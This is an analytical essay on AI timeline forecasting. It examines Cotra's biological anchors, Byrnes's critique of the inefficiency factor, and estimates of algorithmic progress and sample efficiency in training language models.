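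| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute | Inefficiency factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 1e27 FLOP, later raised to 1e28 | 1e3, later 1e4 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples about 30 seconds long | 1e31 FLOP | 1e7 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 FLOP | 3e9 | 10% |
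| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples about nine hours long | 3e34 FLOP | 3e10 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples about a year long | 1e38 FLOP | 1e14 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 1e17 | 10% |

### A thousand lifetimes

Cotra expected a transformative model to use about ten times as much compute per second as a brain, because engineers' designs seemed less sophisticated than nature's. For the lifetime anchor, she thought the factor should be larger than ten.

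Existing models needed far more data than a person does. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five trained on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000. None of these programs was close to transformative, and she didn't expect more capable ones to need much less data.

Larger models also take more compute to train, because they both perform more operations for each second of experience and usually need more experience. A model that takes ten times as much compute to run as a brain would therefore take about a hundred times as much to train.

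Cotra also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, using a brief survey by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers. Inventions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as the natural versions, but used only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. A lifetime of learning seemed to her more like making something than running it.

Her last reason was that evolution may give babies a head start. Engineers might use extra compute finding out how to give a machine the same priors, or the machine might need extra training to catch up.

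Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 lifetimes' compute, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. If the distribution were symmetric, about two-thirds of the probability would lie between a hundredth of a lifetime's compute and 100 million lifetimes' compute, but she skewed it towards higher values.

The data comparison supports the factor less directly than it seems to. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, training took about

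6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3.2e23 FLOP,

or a third of a brain's lifetime compute. It got 100 lifetimes of reading for less than one lifetime of computation because it used only about 3e12 FLOP per second of reading. A need for 100 lifetimes of data would produce Cotra's median only if the model also used 1e16 FLOP per second:

1e16 FLOP/s × 100 lifetimes × 1e9 seconds = 1e27 FLOP.

Her figure of 100 lifetimes also understates how much more text GPT-3 got than a person does. It assumes that a person reads day and night for 32 years, which comes to over two billion words. If a person encounters 200 million words by adulthood, GPT-3 got more than 1,000 times as many.

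### Why the lifetime anchor got only 5 per cent

Even with the factor of 1,000, Cotra thought the lifetime estimate was probably far too low. Given how the models of 2020 scaled, 1e27 FLOP would be enough only if a transformative model could be at least 10,000 times smaller than she expected and could learn from examples a few seconds long. Otherwise, researchers would have to find, within a few years, a way to train a large model on much less data than usual, and she knew of no plausible way to do that.

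She also reasoned that if training were this cheap, somebody would already have done it. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, took about 1e23 FLOP, and several companies could have afforded to spend $30 million to $1 billion on a much larger one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, reducing it less near the top of that range. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 1e28 FLOP.

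Cotra cited inefficient learning both as a reason for the lifetime anchor's factor of 1,000 and as a reason for its low weight. Both uses can be reasonable, but the factor already makes a large allowance for models that need a lot of data to train, so seeing such models shouldn't count much against the anchor.

### Paying for a brain-sized network

For the neural-network anchors, which together have 65 per cent of the weight, Cotra dropped the comparison with a lifetime and calculated how much data a network of about the brain's size would need:

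training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, with a median of 1e16 FLOP. P is the number of parameters, with a median of 3e14, close to the number of synapses in a brain. The number of training examples is K × P^α, where K and α come from how existing models scale. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. It also uses ten times as much compute on each example, so training it takes about 60 times as much compute. The lifetime anchor does not link the amount of data to the model's size.

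H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. A language model gets a signal after every token, but a model that learns to manage a company might have to wait months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and her three neural-network anchors differ only in this number. Her short-horizon median implies about 3e13 examples of 32 seconds each:

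1e16 × 32 × 3e13 ≈ 1e31 FLOP.

The longest horizons rest on the idea that evolution may have produced our ability to learn new skills quickly by selecting on the results of whole lives, with years between generations. If a machine has to acquire this ability in a similar way, each training example is an attempt to learn something over months or years. Cotra's long-horizon estimate of 1e38 FLOP includes the compute needed to make a machine that learns as quickly as a person.

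Most training would probably mix short and long examples, and a small change in the mixture can greatly change the average length. Cotra considered splitting the data across lengths from one second to 32 years, with a fixed share going to the shortest examples, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average example lasts 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

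The genome anchor keeps the long horizons but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. Cotra found this hard to reconcile with experience, because it implied that about $2.25 million of training could have taught a model with about a tenth of a mouse brain's compute how to master a new game within an hour, and nobody had made such a model.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation that animal brains have ever performed. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 1e16 seconds. She assumed that about 1e21 animals were alive at any moment, and that each performed as much computation as a tiny worm:

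1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra was about 90 per cent confident that the estimated amount of computation used by evolution, or less, would be enough. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used, and evolution worked with noisy signals and larger populations than it needed. However, the estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, so repeating evolution could take more.

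### Did Cotra count the same inefficiency twice?

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, argued that the inefficiency factor should be far below one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do most of what people can.) He assumed, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from an understandable learning algorithm, very different from a deep neural network, that nobody has worked out yet but somebody eventually will. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions.

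If they hold, most of Cotra's reasoning no longer applies. A machine that uses the brain's algorithm should need about as much data as a brain, however much GPT-3 needed. It would also be unsurprising that nobody had trained such a machine, because the algorithm doesn't exist yet. He thought training might cost less than $10 million with the algorithm.

Byrnes also accused Cotra of double counting. He thought Carlsmith's conversion of neurons and synapses into FLOP already included the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on a computer. In his energy analogy, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP/s at 5 billion FLOP per joule would use 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain's 20 watts. He argued that it would make no sense to multiply this by another 1,000 just because human inventions are generally less efficient than natural ones.

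A commenter pointed out that Byrnes's energy figure was about a thousand times too high, since a single A100 chip can perform over 1e15 simple operations a second on 250 watts. Byrnes largely accepted the correction, which doesn't affect his logic but reduces the chip's energy disadvantage to a factor of about 12.

The charge of double counting is fair for the comparison with human inventions. Carlsmith was already estimating what a computer would need, and the price of chips includes whatever makes them worse than neurons. The comparison is also weak as a claim about software. Carlsmith's estimate did assume the right software, without allowing for the difficulty of finding it, but the cost of making other inventions is weak evidence of how well engineers can design a learning algorithm.

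Cotra's other reasons don't depend on this comparison. Her data argument concerns the algorithms available at the time, which did need many lifetimes of experience. Byrnes didn't answer her point about priors, and said that some of her reasons would need a long discussion of neuroscience. Cotra didn't get her factor by multiplying her four reasons together, so removing one doesn't reduce it by a definite amount.

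Byrnes argued for a factor below one by comparing running the brain's algorithm directly with simulating the neurons that run it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Some circuits of about 30 neurons produce a repeating rhythm, and a program could replace the circuit with one line that calculates a sine wave. Since 1e24 FLOP is roughly the compute needed for the simulation, the direct method should need less.

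This is persuasive if the brain's algorithm is as simple as Byrnes assumed. He acknowledged in the comments that it might instead be a very complicated one that researchers could find only by searching through many designs. Its compute needs would then be much harder to predict, and the search would require compute too.

Cotra and Byrnes were mostly answering different questions. Cotra asked how much compute training would take with the methods of 2020, and a factor above one is a reasonable answer to that. Byrnes asked how much it would take with a method that nobody had, for which a factor below one is plausible.

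### What forecasters changed their minds about

Some readers later dropped Cotra's reduction for training runs that use little compute. They were impressed by language models such as Google's PaLM, which could pick up tasks from a few examples after training on about 2.5 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime. They thought a better training method might get much more out of the same compute and data, so the algorithm could be the obstacle. Others didn't see this as evidence for the lifetime anchor, since even bees can learn from a few examples. For them, convincing evidence would be models that learn long tasks with little compute after practising mostly on short ones.

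In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come mainly from more compute and with predicting fairly well how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. However, he considers her forecast's median date of about 2050 roughly twenty years too late. Her main error was expecting much slower algorithmic progress than occurred. She expected effective compute, which combines algorithmic progress, hardware and spending, to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times.

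Alexander found that the anchors mattered little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the forecast barely changes if we keep only the middle one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This is because effective compute grows quickly. If it grows 3.6 times a year, cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 brings the forecast forward by a little over five years, and if it grows 10.7 times a year, by about three. At the faster rate, it would take about 13 years to cross the 13 orders of magnitude between the adjusted lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, if growth could continue that long.

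He also argued that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can do with the length of the examples it learned from. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allows for a model that learns to plan far ahead without much training on long tasks. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token and can now do hour-long tasks are evidence for that possibility. No one has yet used anything close to 1e31 FLOP, so the anchor remains untested.

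The lifetime anchor has had something closer to a test. Grok 4's training took about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Alexander's review puts algorithmic progress at about a factor of three a year, so five years of it would make that equivalent to

5e26 × 3^5 = 1.2e29 FLOP

with the methods of 2020. This is 12 times the anchor's adjusted median, and Grok 4 has not had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. The anchor's wide spread allows for such a result, but a factor of 1,000 now looks too low for the methods Cotra was asking about.

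Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra when he correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. In a note added to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* in December 2023, he moved his median date to 2030 or earlier. Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022.

Forecasters can also avoid putting a number on inefficient learning. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team, which forecasts AI progress, guessed that AI systems would start to seriously improve themselves once they could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. Forecasters can use a threshold like this without estimating the brain's compute. The trend in the length of tasks that models can do already reflects how inefficiently they learn, along with everything else that affects their progress. But we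 can't use that trend to estimate how much compute a machine would need if it learned as a brain does.

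## How fast is the compute needed to train a given ability falling?

Cotra's forecast predicted too late a date mainly because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell faster than she expected. Forecasters call this fall algorithmic progress. It matters to the argument from inefficient learning because a machine that takes 500 brain lifetimes of compute to train today may take far fewer in a few years. But algorithmic progress is measured in operations rather than samples, so a lower compute requirement doesn't always mean that machines are learning from less data.

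Researchers measure this decline by choosing a level of performance, finding models that reach it, and comparing how much compute each took to train. Suppose a model from 2020 reached some score with 1e22 FLOP and a model from 2022 reached it with 1e21. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. A developer who uses 1e22 FLOP in 2022 then gets a model that would have taken 1e23 FLOP to train with 2020 methods. Forecasters call the 1e23 figure effective compute.

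This method counts everything except compute, including better training data, as algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress".

### The first measurements

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made the measurement that Cotra relied on. Their baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories. They rebuilt six leading networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and recorded the FLOP used. The newest, EfficientNet B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

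Cotra lowered this rate to a factor of about 1.3 a year because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on general abilities that nobody could yet measure. Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten review that later research found a roughly tenfold difference between the rates for easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

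Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied ImageNet again in 2022 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also gives, runs from 4 to 25 months.

For language models, Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate in 2024. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining fell by a factor of about 3 a year, or 22,000 over the period. With updated data, their interval is 1.5 to 64 a year. They had assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true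 rate might be up to nine times slower. In 2025, Whitfill and two colleagues also estimated a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

### Current estimates

Language models now master most tests within a year or two, so no single test can track their progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

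1. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and a more capable model should score higher.
2. They assumed that capability depends on training compute through the formula C = k × log(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The number b stands for the quality of the developer's methods and data.
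3. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average over three families of models was 0.168.
4. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. If k is small, extra compute explains less of the improvement in models, and the formula attributes more of it to better methods. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fall of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. When they used the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9 times a year, with a range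 of 3 to 40.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, uses a simpler method. For each level on a combined index of test scores, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line shows a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A weighted average across levels shows a fall of 1.76 orders of magnitude, or nearly 60-fold, so the compute needed halves every two months. For the following year, MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

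Trend lines like these often rest on only a few models and can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Medians reduce the effect of such cases, but they can't make up for a shortage of data.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
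|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 times | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Performance in pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly performance in pretraining | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on 38 combined tests | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
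| MIRI, 2025 | Level on a combined index | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times (forecast) |

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for all training, including the stages after pretraining, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, based on a study from 2024.

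### Catching up and pushing ahead

MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for an ability that some model already has. By then, other developers know the ability is possible and can often learn from the model that has it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked with Ho on the combined scale, agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for this catch-up progress.

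Progress from better methods seems slower at the frontier. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute behind leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while improvements that all developers shared made that compute only 7.5 times more efficient. Better techniques had their largest effects on models below the frontier. Catch-up rates may therefore mislead forecasts of when the first machine will match a person, because they describe how soon a second machine would do so with less compute.

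Prices can mislead in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of using a model with a fixed capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, lower profit margins and the tradeoff described earlier, in which developers spend more on training a small model to save on running it. Excluding the effect of cheaper chips, the price falls at close to the same rate as the pretraining compute needed for a given capability.

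### One large change and many small ones

Most of the changes developers made to the details of their networks between 2012 and 2023 saved little compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without particular changes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined factor of 21.7 over an older baseline network, but the measured total was 7.9.

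That baseline was an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, which began replacing it in 2017, can use all earlier tokens directly. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute of typical notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, and estimated where the gains since 2012 came from.

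| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352 times |
| Splitting compute between parameters and data by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 per year and is 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found. Better data might explain some of the difference. The table also depends on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the experiments in an earlier version used 1e18 FLOP or less, at least four orders of magnitude below the scale in the table.

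If most of the gain came from one change that helps more at larger scale, then part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the usual method shows tenfold progress, although nobody improved an algorithm after the switch.

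The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. These models become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

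The transformer learns more efficiently than the LSTM, since it needs less compute and less text to reach the same error. The Chinchilla rule, by contrast, made training more compute efficient but less sample efficient. Developers had been building models with too many parameters for the amount of text used to train them, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training smaller models on more text could save compute.

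Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning methods have saved less than a factor of ten in compute since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He doubts the much higher guess of about 4 times a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in 2025, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use might drop from 60 to 40 per cent. When its engineers bring the share back to 60, they make the chips 1.5 times more productive, but the growth in the company's compute already includes that gain. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and presents this as his best attempt to make sense of Amodei's figure.

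### How much of the progress is better data?

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to train a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient. Ho doubts that changes to the network could explain this, since the two designs are fairly similar, and thinks much of the gain came from better training data.

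*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen 3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen 3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers chose to improve its test scores. Millidge thinks Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen 3 does, which nobody tests for. If he is right, part of the measured progress comes from training on material that resembles the tests.

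Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP each, scored them on ten fairly easy tests, and calculated how much compute each improvement saved.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute saved in total | Compute saved per year |
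|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The two gains overlap considerably. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold reduction in compute, but using the newest recipe with the newest text reduced it only about 15-fold.

The gains from better text come largely from selection. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Which collection does better also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests are multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

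Their total of 1.57 times a year is well below Ho's figure of 3. They suggest that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and they left out synthetic text and examples written by experts. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text as well as good text.

Byrnes had reached a similar split by guesswork. Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes proposed that this 600-fold fall breaks down as

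6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better text) = 600.

He didn't check these numbers in detail, but his 5 and 8 are in the same range as the 3.7 and 12 that Patel and Han later measured.

Better text reduces the number of tokens a model needs, which counts as a gain in sample efficiency even though the learner hasn't improved. A student needs fewer pages from a well-written textbook than from a pile of old newspapers, but she doesn't learn any faster from a given page. Children also don't learn from words that a program has selected from the whole web, so gains from better text show little about whether machines are getting closer to the way people learn.

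### Learning from a stronger model, and training after pretraining

In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a larger or better one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training, so distilled models can make progress look faster than it is. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models when they used their combined scale to estimate algorithmic progress, although developers don't always disclose distillation.

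Distillation also makes training look more sample-efficient than it is. The smaller model can learn from fewer tokens because the larger one was trained on trillions and uses what it learned to generate better examples. Together, the two models have needed at least as much real text as the larger one alone. Distillation therefore can't explain how the first capable model could learn from as few words as a child does, though it can produce more such models with little compute once one exists.

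Training after pretraining is harder to measure because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's figures show that individual techniques usually improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more pretraining compute would. Early reasoning models, which write out their steps at length before answering, improved about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times more compute. Anthropic has informally estimated the trend at 3 times a year, without explaining how it got that number.

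Most of this isn't a gain in learning efficiency either. Reasoning models do better partly because they use much more compute on each answer, and the reinforcement learning used to train them takes hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. These methods have used more practice to add abilities that more pretraining might not have given a model at any affordable price.

### Has sample efficiency improved?

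In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubts that developers have made training much more sample-efficient in the last few years. He thinks they have mainly broadened and improved the data, and used more compute to produce it. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this because it uses compute to produce more training examples.

One of his arguments that data must matter most is that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and developers can copy data by querying a rival's public model but can't copy its training tricks that way. This is weak evidence because developers also share many of their methods in published papers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also reports that the compute needed for the same capability differs by up to 61 times between developers, so some of them evidently have methods or data that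 others haven't managed to copy.

His experiment with Han is better evidence, because it includes comparisons in which the text stays the same and only the recipe changes. We can convert its result from compute into tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who wants a better model should increase parameters and tokens by about the same factor, so compute grows roughly with the square of the tokens. A recipe that needs 3.7 times less compute then needs about

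√3.7 = 1.9

times fewer tokens. That is an improvement of about 11 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, which is small next to a gap of 100,000.

By the same conversion, the transformer's saving is much larger, with about 19 times fewer tokens needed than for an LSTM at 2023 scale. But the transformer dates from 2017, and Patel's claim is about recent years. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried to separate gains that let a model use fewer tokens from gains that let it use fewer parameters. Most of the progress seemed to come from using fewer tokens, but small changes to the fitting method sometimes reversed the result.

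Patel and Han's experiment is limited here too, because its largest runs used about fifty million times less compute than Grok 4 and it tested only published recipes. Leading companies may have private methods for learning more from each token. Still, we have no public evidence of a large recent improvement, and Patel is probably right about how the leading models got better.

Developers have had little reason to improve sample efficiency, so we can't conclude that it is hard to improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year. Patel and Han write that leading models train on up to 100 times the amount of data recommended under the Chinchilla rule, to reduce the compute needed to run them.

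Researchers who limited the data and tried to get more out of it have often succeeded. The practice Atari agents needed fell about 500-fold in under seven years, and models trained on about as many words as a child hears now come close to people on grammar tests. In the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, entrants matched a standard model trained on ten times as much text, but they used several hundred times as much compute.

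The LessWrong essay predicts that trades like the one in the Slowrun will become more common. Some techniques still save both data and compute, but as developers use these up, further savings in data will increasingly require extra compute. According to the essay, a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, is unlikely to change this trend much. Researchers have proposed many optimisers, yet Adam, which is more than ten years old, is still widely used, and newer ones such as Muon have brought modest gains.

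The usual measure of algorithmic progress counts only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it misses improvements in sample efficiency. By this measure, the Slowrun entries would count as several hundred times worse, even though they needed only a tenth of the text.

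## If the trend continues, when would machines learn as efficiently as people?

Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many operations as a brain performs from birth to adulthood, on the central estimate. If the compute needed to train a model of that ability falls by the same factor every year, it reaches one lifetime's compute after

years = log(500) ÷ log(yearly factor).

At a threefold fall per year, closing the gap would take 5.7 years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take 3.5 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the gap would close in early 2031 at the slower rate, or around the start of 2029 at the faster one.

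Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range and includes two more rates, the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured in small models and Ho's best guess of 10 for all stages of training.

| Yearly fall in training compute | High brain estimate (gap of 5) | Central estimate (gap of 500) | Low brain estimate (gap of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
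| 1.57 times | 3.6 years | 14 years | 24 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 0.9 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | 0.7 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

The dates range from spring 2026, which has already passed, to 2049. If the brain needed 1e21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, Grok 4 would have used 2,000 times less compute than a brain.

A more elaborate forecast gives a similar date. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, and it predicted AGI in 2030. The forecast isn't independent support, because Crox used the same threefold rate of algorithmic progress.

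This calculation holds ability fixed at Grok 4's level, but developers mostly use better methods to train more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, they could use about 3,000 times more by 2030. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 1.5 million lifetimes of brain computation. The newest models would then be moving further from the brain's figure, even as the compute needed to match older models fell towards it.

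### What would the machine have to match?

We can do the same calculation for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and trained with about 21 lifetimes of compute. The compute needed to match it should have fallen to one lifetime by late 2024 at the sixfold rate, or by the end of 2025 at the threefold rate. Even if someone can now train a model as good as GPT-4 with 1e24 FLOP, few people would conclude that machines learn as efficiently as humans, because GPT-4 can't do everything a person can.

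Grok 4 has the same problem. It knows far more than any one person but is worse at learning new things. The gap may be much smaller than 500-fold for a model with only one person's knowledge. But 5e26 FLOP wasn't enough to produce a model that can learn a new job as a person does, and nobody knows how much would be.

The 500-fold gap therefore compares two learners that ended up with different abilities, while the yearly rates come from models that score about the same on the same tests. Dividing the gap by a yearly rate gives a date when models with a given level of ability become much more efficient to train, rather than a date when machines match people.

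### The gap in words

A language model is trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a person hears or reads. If that gap shrank by a factor of 3 each year, it would close in 10.5 years, and at a factor of 6 it would close in 6.4 years. But those rates describe reductions in the operations needed for training, and a method can save operations while using more data, as the Chinchilla rule did.

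If we again convert compute to tokens by taking the square root, a threefold fall in compute becomes a 1.7-fold fall in tokens, and the time to close the gap doubles. Based on the results Patel and Han got by changing only the model recipe, closing the gap would take more than a century.

Researchers have measured sample efficiency directly in games and simulated robots. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses training curves from published papers to compare how many steps of experience different programs needed to reach the same score. It also estimates the trend for continuous control, in which a program moves a simulated body. Progress was fastest when the program worked from images.

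| Rate | Yearly fall in data, or time for it to halve | Years to close a 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute falling 3 times a year, converted to tokens | 1.7 times | 21 |
| Compute falling 6 times a year, converted to tokens | 2.4 times | 13 |
| Better recipes and better text, 2019 to 2025, converted | 1.25 times | about 50 |
| Better recipes only, 2019 to 2025, converted | 1.11 times | more than 100 |
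| Atari games (Dorner) | 10 to 18 months | 14 to 25 |
| Control from the body's position and speed (Dorner) | 5 to 24 months | 7 to 33 |
| Control from images (Dorner) | 4 to 9 months | 6 to 12 |

The last three rows are encouraging only if language models improve like game-playing agents, and there is little sign that they do. Dorner's figures come from a period of rapid improvement from a very poor start, and progress on Atari with two hours of play has slowed since 2021. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says it is unclear how much, if at all, the sample efficiency of language model training has improved.

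The target is uncertain too, because a machine might match a person without closing the whole gap. Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 13 years at the 1.7-fold rate and more than 60 at the rate for recipes alone.

### Can the gains continue?

All these calculations assume that researchers will keep finding improvements at the same pace. The longest record for a single level of performance, which Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, shows a slower pace, at which a 500-fold fall in compute would take about 12 years. Matching Grok 4 will also become a fairly easy task over time, and compute has fallen about ten times more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones. At a tenth of the threefold pace, the 500-fold fall would take 57 years instead of 5.7.

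Much of the past progress also came from a single invention. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the gains between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The other gains they counted amount to about 23 per cent a year, which would close a 500-fold gap in 30 years. A forecaster who uses a higher rate assumes another invention as important as the transformer. There may be one, but the trend is weak evidence for it.

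The gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that at 1e16 FLOP, a tiny training run, a decade of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over the same period. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if developers stopped increasing their training compute.

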